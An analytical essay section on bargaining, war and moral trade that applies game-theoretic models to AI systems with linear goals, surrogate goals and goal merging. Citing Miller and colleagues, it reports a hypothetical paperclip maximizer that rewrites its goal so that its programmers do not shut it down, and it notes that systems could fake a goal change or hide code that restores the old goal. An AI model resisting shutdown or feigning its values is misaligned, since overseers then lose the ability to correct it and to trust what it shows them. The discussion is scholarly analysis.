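MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to the division of galaxies. They imagine a future society where most people hold common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could build the society it likes in the Milky Way, while the utilitarians settle every other reachable galaxy. Each group would then have a future almost as good, by its own standards, as if it had controlled everything. Forethought's summary of their essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives a similar example in which environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems keep only the Earth and the utilitarians take the distant galaxies.

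If a million galaxies were within reach, the utilitarians would give up only a millionth of what they want by leaving one to the majority. They would be foolish to risk the rest in a war over it. The majority would lose almost nothing it values by giving up the other galaxies.

The arrangement works only if the majority does not mind what happens elsewhere. If the majority regards the utilitarians' projects as an abomination, its goal covers all the galaxies, like that of the party that abhorred the breeding of fighting animals wherever it happened. A goal is satiable in the relevant sense only if the agent that holds it can be content while others use the remaining resources as they please.

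Differences of other kinds help as well. Forethought lists several that could survive in a technologically advanced society:

- Some groups may want planets suitable for life, while others want to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos.
- Some may care more about the solar system than about distant galaxies.
- Some may want resources soon, perhaps to help people alive today, while others don't mind waiting.
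- Some may dislike risk. Nobody can be sure whether aliens have already settled a remote galaxy, so a cautious group could take the nearby ones and leave the gamble to a group that doesn't mind it.

### Why similar goals can have less to trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that mutual gains from trade are especially unlikely between views that are linear in resources and don't discount the future. On such views, each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, and worth as much later as now, so neither side gains by trading a larger share later for a smaller one now. If each view also has its own very specific idea of the best use of matter, a compromise is unlikely to achieve much more, by either side's standards, than each could achieve with its own share. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for exceptions in which one use of a resource serves both views.

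Agents with linear goals can still gain from trade. Suppose half of the available matter is iron and half is hydrogen. One agent values a ton of iron three times as much as a ton of hydrogen, and the other has the reverse preference. If each agent values the whole stock at 1, an even split of both materials is worth 0.5 to each. If each instead takes all of the material it prefers, each gets 0.75. That gain is larger than the gain from avoiding a war that would destroy a tenth of the stock. The pessimistic case requires both agents to want the same matter for its quantity alone. Agents whose technology let them use almost any matter or energy for their purposes would come close to that.

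Two people with similar values may therefore have less to offer each other than two with very different ones. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care above all about worship, but of different deities, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both deities at once. Anything that would help Annie build a temple would also help Bob build a rival one, so neither can easily give it up. Annie could more easily make a deal with Claudia, for instance by leaving a forest alone in return for a building plot in town. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "narcissism of small differences" effect. Trade depends on whether two parties compete for the same things, and a shared sense of what is important can make such competition more likely.

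This argument is consistent with linear agents avoiding war. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare trade with a situation in which the holders of each view peacefully keep and use what they already have. Annie and Bob may gain nothing over that, but both would still rather keep their halves of a town than burn down a tenth of it in a fight for the whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether trade could give people a future close to the best possible by the standards of the correct moral view. Two linear agents who split everything evenly each get half of what they could have had, which is far from the best possible but better than the 0.45 each would expect from an even-odds fight that destroys a tenth.

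The share of resources that holders of a linear view control before trading starts is therefore crucial, as Forethought points out. A majority with common-sense values could do nearly as well with one galaxy as with a million. But holders of a linear view who start with a hundredth of the resources, and find nothing to trade, end up with about a hundredth of what they want. This gives them a strong motive to improve their starting position, and force is one way to do that.

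### When fighting costs almost nothing

Linear agents gain from a bargain only by sharing the steel that a war would destroy, so the less a war would destroy, the more easily their bargain fails. If a war would destroy a thousandth of the steel, two evenly matched linear agents would both accept any split that gives the first between 0.4995 and 0.5005 of it. But if each slightly overrates itself and puts its own chance of winning at 0.501, each demands a little over 0.5004 of the steel, and the two demands add up to more than all of it. A satiable agent could overrate its chances far more without preventing a bargain, because it would ask for only 1 per cent of the steel even if it were sure of winning.

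The relevant d is the fraction of what the parties themselves want that the fighting uses up. It could be very small for agents that want nothing but matter, but it rarely is in human wars, partly because people care about the dead. An agent that values only paperclips would count a lost army as tons of metal. A war that humans would regard as a catastrophe could use up almost nothing that agent values if it left the mines and factories standing.

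Even so, a war that uses up no resources is hard to imagine, because building weapons takes material and energy, and using them wastes some of both. The bargaining zone closes completely only if there is another cause, such as a peace that also uses up many resources.

### Paying for deterrence forever

A model by Powell can put numbers on Eisenhower's worry about the endless cost of deterrence. In the model, two states share a yearly income of 1 and decide each year how much of it to spend on arms. A state that attacks and wins takes over the other's income and never has to arm again, while a state that loses gets nothing. The war permanently destroys a fraction d of the income.

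Suppose each state owns half of the income and has to spend 0.04 a year to deter the other. Peace then leaves each with 0.46 a year. If a state arms specially for an attack, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.52. With d at 0.1, the winner gets 0.9 a year, so an attack is worth 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.468 a year to a very patient state, which is more than it gets from peace. A payment from one state to the other can't make peace acceptable to both, because they would need 0.468 each, or 0.936 in total, and peace gives them only 0.92.

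Under Powell's general condition for very patient states, at least one state prefers war if d is smaller than the sum of both states' arms spending and the advantage of attacking over being attacked. Here, the two states spend a total of 0.08 on arms. The advantage of attacking is how much it raises a state's chance of winning, multiplied by what survives the war. A state's chance is 0.52 if it attacks and 0.48 if it is attacked, so the advantage is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. The sum is 0.116, which is larger than d (0.1), so at least one state prefers war. If deterrence required each state to spend 0.03 instead of 0.04, the sum would fall to 0.096 and neither would attack.

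Patience makes this kind of war more likely, because an attack means a year of heavy spending now in return for savings later. Suppose the attacker spends 0.10 on arms in the year of the war, which leaves it 0.40 to enjoy. If it values each year's income at 99 per cent of the previous year's, peace is worth 46 in total and an attack 46.7. At 80 per cent, peace is worth 2.30 and an attack 2.27, so it keeps the peace. Agents that don't discount the future therefore have the most to gain from a war that ends the need for deterrence.

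*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) argues that scholars have neglected such wars and that these wars can leave both sides better off. In the example, if deterrence took 0.06 a year from each state, peace would be worth 0.44 to each, while war would be worth 0.45 even if neither had the advantage of attacking. An outsider who tried to prevent this war by making it more destructive could leave both states worse off. If d rose to 0.13, war would be worth 0.435 to each, so they might stay at peace and get 0.44, less than the 0.45 they expected from the original war.

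Coe explains the 2003 Iraq War by the cost of maintaining the balance of power between the United States and Iraq. He also considers other ways peace can be costly. Extracting tribute, for example, gives its victims less reason to produce, and Coe traces the American War of Independence to this effect. These are interpretations of complicated events, and Coe says earlier work had not shown that costly peace could explain real wars.

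Coe also mentions a related model by Slantchev, in which states borrow to arm and the need to repay the debt in peacetime can lead to war. In a simple version, two evenly matched states each owe foreign lenders 0.12 of the prize, and a defeated state never repays. Peace leaves each state with 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38. If war destroys 0.1 of the prize (d = 0.1), the winner keeps 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78, so fighting is worth 0.39 to each state. Fighting is worth more than peace because it cancels one of the debts, a loss that falls on the lenders. They would do better to forgive a quarter of the debt. If each state owed only 0.09, peace would be worth 0.41 to it and fighting 0.405, so neither would attack, and the lenders would collect 0.18 instead of the 0.12 they could expect after a war.

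Like Powell, Coe traces such wars to an underlying problem of trust or information. If an enforcer made both states disarm, each would have 0.5 a year, which is more than any of these wars offers, so values alone don't make most costly-peace wars unavoidable. Each state may still need to spend on defense against third parties, but a victor would have to pay for that too, so that spending doesn't favor war.

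States may sometimes manage to disarm without an enforcer. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019), in *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, studied two parties that could either leave things as they are without arming or fight over part of their combined output. They found that unarmed peace can emerge, depending on how destructive war is, how secure each party's output is and how resources are initially distributed. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could police a treaty between countries, if each country could verify that the other's military systems were built to obey the treaty.

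### Whether space favors attack or defense

Agents with linear goals would have reason to spread beyond the Earth, since nearly all matter is elsewhere. Whether they could then live in peace depends partly on how hard it is to attack across the distances between them. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have different distances in mind.

Attackers may have the advantage near Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, moving and supplying spacecraft, and tracking objects in orbit all help attackers and make conflict in space more likely. He thinks the US Space Force could offset this by prioritizing defensive technology and tactics and by sharing more information.

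The essay *Colder Wars* argues that an attacker in an interstellar war would have the advantages of speed and surprise. An attack could come from any direction with little warning and devastate a planet. The attacker could accelerate an asteroid or small moon to a good fraction of the speed of light, and blowing it up on the way would only produce a cloud of fragments with the same mass. The threat of retaliation might not deter this, because the victim may not know whom to blame. For example, the attacker could steal an icy body from the outskirts of one solar system and throw it at another. The essay concedes that a planet can carry more armor than a fleet, shed heat into its oceans and build bigger lasers. But an asteroid could also carry lasers, which would only have to survive until impact. The essay leaves open which side would win.

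This argument is strongest against a civilization on one planet. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) likewise assumes that no defense can be perfect, but points out that settlements in the outer reaches of a star system could survive the first attack. It would always be much harder to produce a weapon that reliably destroys everyone, and the up-to-date intelligence to aim it, than a force that can strike back. Conquest looks even harder. *Against the Empire* (2008) expects interstellar expansion to be expensive even into empty space, and astronomically more so if colonizers had to take occupied systems by force.

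The greater the distance between attacker and defender, the greater the defender's advantage. Light takes about 2.5 million years to travel from the Andromeda galaxy to the Milky Way, so an attacker aiming a beam from there would see each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably over such periods, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then. A missile could correct its aim on the way, but it would travel more slowly than light, which would give the defenders a chance to see it coming and deflect it.

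Forethought points out that if settled star systems are this hard to take, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Linear agents would then lose far more by going to war than they could gain. Forethought considers this plausible but not certain, and notes that earlier periods when defense had the advantage, such as the age of castles, ended when new weapons appeared.

The worst case may be when neither attack nor defense has a large advantage. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modeled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and to destroy relatively little. In between, states have to arm heavily to deter each other.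 The last two cases are both dangerous for linear agents. If war would destroy little, avoiding it leaves them little extra to share, and heavy arming can use up what they would save by not fighting.

Verification would be especially hard between stars. *MAD with Aliens?* observes that one civilization could hardly check another's assurances without visiting it. Each might therefore feel it had to stay armed forever, and even a small drain on resources adds up for an agent that never discounts the future. If staying armed used up 0.02 per cent of the resource every million years, it would consume a fifth of it in a billion years. A war that destroyed a tenth of the resource and removed the need to stay armed would waste less over that period.

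Some weapons could greatly increase the resources needed for the guard. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact) and vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path. Any of many independent groups might eventually set off such a disaster, so preventing it would take extremely widespread and effective government. If war might destroy the whole prize, both sides stand to lose more by fighting, which widens the zone of agreement. But the policing needed to prevent such a disaster would use up resources in peacetime, and a party might be tempted to eliminate its neighbors while it still could. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* is more hopeful.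 Replying to Phil Torres, it calls his picture of conflict among space settlers Hobbesian and largely flawed.

Even if defense eventually has the advantage, it can't protect anyone's claim to a galaxy before they get there. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach. A power that gained control of the Earth shortly before that became possible might end up owning nearly everything. For a linear agent that doesn't discount the future, a war on Earth would put all those galaxies at stake, and the damage on Earth would be a tiny part of the harm. If the war merely delayed settlement enough to put one galaxy in a million out of reach, d would be 0.000001 and the bargaining zone would shrink almost to a point. If it also carried a 2 per cent chance of leaving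 nobody able to settle space at all, d would be about 0.02, and two evenly matched powers could agree on any share from 0.49 to 0.51. They would have far more room to bargain if one of them wanted only the Earth.

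## Ways of creating a bargain where none existed

Parties that would reject every settlement of a dispute on its own may still accept one as part of a wider deal. They may also find a use for the disputed resource that pleases both, or leave the dispute unsettled and agree to fight less destructively. AI systems might even merge or rewrite their goals.

### Adding another issue

Suppose A and B dispute whose law will govern marriage and whose will govern trade, and neither question allows a middle position. Each side has an even chance of winning a war over both, and the war would destroy a fifth of what the winner gained. They can't settle marriage alone without an enforceable lottery, because the side that gave way would get nothing. But they can settle both questions together if A puts 0.7 of its total concern on marriage and 0.3 on trade, while B does the reverse. If A then decides marriage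 law and B decides trade law, each gets 0.7, more than the 0.4 it expects from war. The deal needs no enforcer, since neither side could gain by reopening the fight. If both sides put 0.7 on marriage, the side that got trade would get only 0.3 and would fight.

Negotiators call this issue linkage, and it can work between moral views too. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares much more about animals than about world poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. He agrees to stop eating meat, and in return she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul's change of diet raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor. Ord calls any exchange made possible by differences in moral views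 a moral trade.

Unlike Victoria and Paul, the traders in another of Ord's examples are on opposite sides of a dispute. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. An onlooker points out that the gifts will cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. They don't have to agree on how effective the two campaigns are. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well, each values the original pair of gifts only as much as a single $500 gift to their own campaign. Both will then prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their campaign. The trade doesn't resolve the dispute over guns, but it saves the money they would have spent on fighting it, and it is possible only because they agree on something else.

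A dispute that looks like a single issue may contain several. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning control of the future through a powerful AI system. Victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, so each expects 50 from fighting. But the ecologists care more about large, majestic animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this outcome at about 60, so both would gain even if a fight destroyed nothing. The terms still depend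 on power, since a side with a 70 per cent chance of victory expects 70 and would demand more than 60.

Adding another issue to the negotiation can also outweigh a moral objection to agreeing. Suppose each side counts any agreement as a loss of 0.12, and a fight would destroy only 0.2 of the prize. Settling then leaves the two sides 0.04 worse off in total than fighting. If A can also open a port to B, and A would lose 0.02 and B would gain 0.10 from this, a package of peace and port access leaves them with 0.04 to share. This works only if the port has to stay closed during a war. If B could rent it during the war, and neither side objected morally to a lease, they would gain 0.08 from the lease alone and would do better to trade and keep fighting.

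Ord observes that moral trade is strikingly rare, and sees lack of trust as the main practical obstacle. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and she can't be sure that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity. It closed before any trades took place, presumably because of unresolved questions about campaign finance law. Larger organizations have had more success. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in return for protected areas in the Amazon, and more than 140 similar swaps have followed, according to Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*

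Pelc also surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to trades like the one between Rebecca and Christopher, even over abortion, though support was lower than for trades over party politics. People with stronger views, who are the most likely to need such trades, were less willing. Respondents worried most that the other side wouldn't keep its word, and next that such deals turn beliefs into commodities. Pelc adds that polarization leaves less to trade, because once religion, culture and morals all line up with party, the two sides are opposed on all but a few issues.

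Linkage fails if one side values the disputed thing more than anything anyone could add to the deal. It also fails if the two sides are strictly opposed on every issue.

### Uses that serve both sides

A hybrid good is a use of resources that is valuable under two different views. In Forethought's example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

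Suppose two parties with linear goals have equal claims to a resource. If they split it, each gets half of what it could have achieved with the whole. If they spend it all on a hybrid good that gives each a fraction h of its ideal, both do better only if h is above one half. Such a hybrid can create a bargain where none existed. For example, suppose two evenly matched sides each count agreeing as a loss of 0.12, and fighting would destroy 0.2. Each expects 0.4 from a fight. An equal split is worth 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 to each, so they fight. A hybrid with h = 0.55 is worth 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43, so they settle.

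If the parties' claims are unequal, they may need to put only part of the resource into a hybrid and give the rest to the stronger party. Suppose a fight would destroy nothing, and A expects 0.6 from it while B expects 0.4. A would refuse to put the whole resource into a hybrid worth 0.55 to each. But if they put four-fifths of it into the hybrid and A keeps the rest, A gets 0.64 and B gets 0.44.

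Good hybrids may become harder to find as technology improves. Today, people who think only pleasure matters and people who think only satisfied preferences matter both want everyone to be healthy. Forethought expects the two groups to want different things once they can design lives more precisely, because a life of the greatest possible bliss might contain hardly any preferences. The paperclip maker and the staple maker already have this problem, since a piece of wire can't be both a good paperclip and a good staple. If two goals are strictly opposed, so that one side's score is always 1 minus the other's, there are no hybrids, because no use of the resource can give both sides more than half.

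### Merging two goals

Two AI systems, A and B, could also build a successor that pursues both their goals. It would choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of their utilities, giving A's utility a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w.

Suppose two systems, A and B, each get utility equal to the square root of their share of a resource. If they would otherwise fight for all of it, with even chances and no damage, each has an expected utility of 0.5. A merged successor that weighted their goals equally would divide the resource in half, giving each a utility of about 0.71, so both prefer to merge. Both would accept any weight on A's goal between about 0.37 and 0.63.

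The acceptable weights change with the disagreement outcome. If A has a 0.8 chance of winning a fight, it expects 0.8 from fighting and would reject equal weights, which give it only 0.71. A needs its goal to have a weight of at least 0.57, and B, which expects only 0.2 from fighting, will accept a weight on A's goal of up to 0.83. The successor's values would therefore reflect its makers' relative strength, regardless of the merits of their goals.

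When two systems have linear goals, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of them may pursue only one. If a ton of steel makes as many paperclips as staples, and paperclips have a weight of 0.51, the successor will make only paperclips. To prevent this, the two systems would have to write fixed shares of the steel into its instructions. The merger would then divide the steel as an ordinary treaty would, but neither original system would remain to break the agreement.

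That can still be valuable. The two states in the arms example each got 0.46 a year from an armed peace and 0.468 from attacking. A single successor with no rival to guard against could devote 0.5 to each of their goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a similar alliance between a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer. To create trust, each rewrites its own goal to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally.

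Weighting cannot produce a compromise between a goal that has lexical priority and an ordinary one. If the smallest gain for a shrine matters more than everything else, any positive weight on the shrine makes the successor serve it first in every choice, and a weight of zero makes the successor ignore it. If two faiths both want the same shrine above all, the weights only determine which of them gets it.

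A weighted sum can't combine strictly opposed goals either. If B's utility is A's with the sign reversed, the sum equals (2w − 1) times A's utility, where w is the weight on A. The successor serves A if w is above one half, serves B if it is below, and is indifferent between all outcomes if it is exactly one half.

A merged goal can also lead to an outcome that one of the original parties would have hated. In Miller and colleagues' continuation of the story, the allies meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their merged goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximizer then works to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change that would be bad by its original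 goal. But a partner might then trust it less, fearing that it could easily stop valuing thumbtacks.

### Rewriting one's own goal

An AI system usually has good reason to keep its goal, since a later version with a different goal would do less to achieve the original one. Miller and colleagues argue that it may nevertheless gain by changing its goal if other agents matter to its success and can at least partly observe what it wants. In their example, programmers are considering turning off a paperclip maximizer because they fear what it might do once it is powerful. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. It therefore rewrites itself to care about their wishes as much as about paperclips. This is a good deal by its old standard, because it will make some paperclips instead of none.

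The same ability can also destroy bargains. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that has visibly made itself prefer no deal to any share below $80 will probably get $80. If both do this, their demands add up to $160, so no division is acceptable to both, even though every division was before.

Other agents would also have reason to suspect that a system's change of goal was fake, since the system would serve its old goal better by pretending to change or by hiding a program that would later restore that goal. Miller and colleagues therefore expect such systems to put effort into making their goals easy to verify.

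Self-modification mainly solves problems of trust. A system uses its current goal to judge whether changing that goal is worthwhile, so two strictly opposed systems have no pair of changes that both would approve. An agent that regards giving up its values as a betrayal would refuse for a similar reason.

Miller and colleagues also describe how an agent could benefit from its enemies' attacks. A paperclip maximizer that expects attacks could visibly make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of maximizing paperclips.

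### Agreeing on how to fight

A surrogate goal uses the same method to make threats harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent run his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his agent in advance to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Alice must be able to see that the agent really treats the two as equally bad, or she will go back to threatening the advertisements.

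Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build this into language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly, but two other methods made the models respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way. The first was further training on examples. In the second, a model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then answered the translation in a fresh context, with no sign that the real threat was harmless. This three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained models. These were older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they could only give in or refuse, whereas a real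 target might have many other responses.

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have behaved. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it. Whether they demand or yield, both representatives will arm their countries, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

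The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the army at home and make any demand in person. Each country would also get its representative to treat a clash of demands as though it were a war, for example by cutting the representative's pay after a clash. Each country's instructions would apply only if the other country gave the same ones.

| What the representatives do | Countries' payoffs if armed | Representatives' payoffs under the new instructions | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
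|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries don't need to predict these choices or agree on who deserves the desert, because each does at least as well as before in every row. If each representative demanded the desert a quarter of the time, for example, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a version for computer programs, which replace the result with one both sides prefer whenever their original strategies would have clashed.

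These schemes depend on everyone being able to see what the representatives want. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids this by using only promises that outsiders can check afterwards. In its example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both announce claims, they get 2 each, and if both send navies, they fight and get −10 each. When each expects to get 5, no settlement can satisfy both, because they can get at most 7 between them.

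Instead, each country secretly writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their choices together. A lottery they agreed on beforehand for each combination of choices then decides what they actually do. On average, this turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so 5 and 0 become 5 and 2, and 2 each becomes 3.2 each. War becomes −4 by this formula, which the countries could achieve with an even chance of fighting or sharing control. The published table has −5.5, apparently by mistake. The payoffs keep the same order and relative spacing, so neither country has a reason to choose differently. Both gain even though they still disagree about who would have won, but they may end up at war.

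A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), also allows payments between the parties or to an outsider. Suppose two players would each lose 9 in a clash, while every other outcome is worth 6 to them in total. They agree to write down their choices instead of acting on them directly. If the written choices clash, the players carry out an outcome worth 6 but give an outsider 24, so each still loses 9. They can't keep the 24, because they would then have less reason to avoid a clash, but they can sell the right to it in advance. An outsider who puts the chance of a clash at 1 in 36 would pay up to two-thirds of a unit, which the players can share whether or not their choices clash.

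Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, given a willing buyer, this scheme fails only if the outcomes the players might reach all have the same total utility and no other outcome has a higher total. It can therefore help in almost any conflict except one between strictly opposed goals. But it assumes that the players can transfer utility like money, which they can't do with a sacred value. The players must also agree on which improvement to choose. This can itself be a bargaining problem, and payments tend to make it harder. A side that regards any dealings with its enemy as complicity might reject even an agreement about how to fight.

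### Bargaining with someone who makes threats

A party known to make concessions to avoid harm gives others a reason to threaten it. In the earlier example, each side counts agreeing as a loss of 0.12, A demands at least 0.60, and B will concede no more than 0.56. Suppose A credibly threatens to do B further harm worth 0.10 if they don't agree, and carrying out the threat would also do A harm worth 0.02. A will now accept as little as 0.58, and B will concede up to 0.66. The threat has created a zone of agreement, but every deal in it is worse for B than the war B expected before the threat.

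MacAskill and Moorhouse regard threats as a serious objection to their hopes for moral trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. On many moral views, bad things outweigh good things of the same size, so carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the benefits of trade. Even if nobody carries one out, people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion, since they may be less willing to make threats themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even at some sacrifice. But they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

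Surrogate goals protect Bob only from the harm of carried-out threats. His agent may still give in to a threat and leave the market. Surrogate goals also don't work against an opponent who wants to hurt Bob for its own sake, since burning money wouldn't satisfy that opponent.

Refusing all trade wouldn't protect Bob either, because Alice only needs to know what he cares about. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system could visibly make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would gain by trying it. The system would then have to tell blackmail from ordinary bargaining. Someone who won't accept less than $80 of the $100 looks like a blackmailer, but a barista also refuses to hand over a coffee until the customer pays. One possible test is whether a party threatens to leave the other worse off than if the two had never met, which Alice does and the barista doesn't. The test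 is less useful for rivals who already share a border or a holy city, since they may not agree on what each would have had without the other.

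## How common such conflicts are among human principals

AI systems will bargain on behalf of people, companies and governments, so it matters how often these principals have had no bargain that both sides would accept. Researchers can't count such cases directly, because they can see that two sides fought and how the fighting ended, but not the worst terms each would have accepted. Talks can collapse through bluffing or distrust even when an acceptable bargain is available, so a failed negotiation doesn't show that there wasn't one.

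Late settlements are also hard to interpret, because a treaty shows only that a bargain existed by the time the parties signed it. Suppose two sides each count any agreement as a loss of 0.12 of the prize and expect a war to destroy 0.2 of it. Their combined loss from an agreement would be 0.24, more than the war would destroy, so they have no bargain and they fight. Ten years later their weapons are more destructive, and both expect further fighting to destroy 0.3 of the prize. A bargaining range 0.06 wide now exists, and they sign a treaty that they couldn't have signed ten years earlier.

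### How wars end

Many statistics on how wars end come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group. Its codebook (UCDP 2010) defines a victory as one side capitulating or being eliminated by the other, and a ceasefire as an agreement between the main parties to stop military operations. Many wars have neither outcome, nor a peace agreement. The program stops listing them as active because battle deaths fall below its threshold of 25 a year or because a rebel group becomes too disorganized to count. *How and when armed conflicts end*, which introduced data for 1946 to 2005, found that fighting ceased in this way more often than it ended in victory or a peace agreement. The pattern held across types of conflict, including wars between states.

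Clear endings have since become even rarer, according to Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2025* (2025). The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the two published figures.

| How the conflict ended | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive victory | 49% | 9% |
| Peace agreement | 23% | 4% |
| Any other way | 28% | 87% |

The figures do not show that 96 per cent of recent wars had no acceptable bargain. Two armies that stop fighting without signing an agreement may have found an arrangement that both prefer to continuing the war. Other wars die down because one side runs out of recruits or money, which is little evidence of what that side would have accepted.

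The fall in peace agreements also seems too steep for a change in values to explain by itself. Vision of Humanity's *Record conflicts drive peace to historic low as AI warfare surges* connects it with weaker international institutions and less agreement among the great powers. Those institutions and powers used to broker and guarantee settlements, so on this account many recent wars had a bargain both sides could accept but no one to enforce it. But the wars of the 2010s were different disputes from those of the 1970s, and some of the fall may come from what the newer belligerents wanted.

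A conflict recorded as settled can include a party that never agreed to the settlement. Under a later codebook, UCDP counts a whole conflict as having ended in agreement if one rebel group signs a peace agreement and violence by the others dies down in the same year. The most uncompromising faction may have stopped fighting only because it was too weak to carry on alone.

### Wars over religious demands

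If incompatible values often eliminate bargains, wars over religious demands should end in settlement less often than other wars. *Fighting with Faith* (Svensson 2007) tested this on every pairing of a government and a rebel group that fought in a civil war between 1989 and 2003. Where either side had made explicit religious claims, the two were significantly less likely to reach a negotiated settlement. Whether the two sides belonged to different religious traditions made no difference.

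By contrast, an older study found that religious identity did matter. According to E-IR, a website on international relations, Leng and Regan compared more than 700 mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995 and found that religious differences between the parties hindered mediators. They attributed this to poor communication, which a better mediator might overcome.

Svensson argues that parties with religious demands come to see the issue as indivisible. According to E-IR, Svensson also holds that religion makes territory or control of the government more valuable to the combatants. Greater value only narrows the range of agreements both sides would accept, while indivisibility can eliminate it if the parties also refuse to draw lots, take turns or accept compensation. We would expect a lower rate of settlement in either case, so we can't use the data to distinguish between the two explanations.

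Settlements of such wars may also be less durable. Tarr's dissertation analysed every year of peace after a civil war between 1980 and 2006, using a statistical model of how long peace lasts. The results suggest that war is more likely to return after religious conflicts over indivisible territory. This could be because both sides accepted a bargain only out of exhaustion, or because nobody enforced it.

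Researchers who specialize in these wars are cautious about calling religious demands non-negotiable. Political Violence at a Glance's *What We Know* says "we do not (yet) know" whether they are, while accepting that such demands go with longer and more intense wars. Nilsson and Svensson's *Jihadist Peace* attributes the persistence of Islamist civil wars to uncertainty. When a local rebellion presents itself as part of a worldwide struggle, its opponents can't easily judge how strong or determined it is, because foreign fighters and money may or may not arrive. This is a problem of private information, and the paper's remedy is to detach both the rebels and the government from their foreign networks so that the war becomes a local dispute again.

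Findings from a related project, *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?*, suggest that parties can deal with other issues without resolving their religious disagreement, once they agree on how to handle it. Some wars between world-views ended without such an agreement, when the wider population stopped mobilizing for them.

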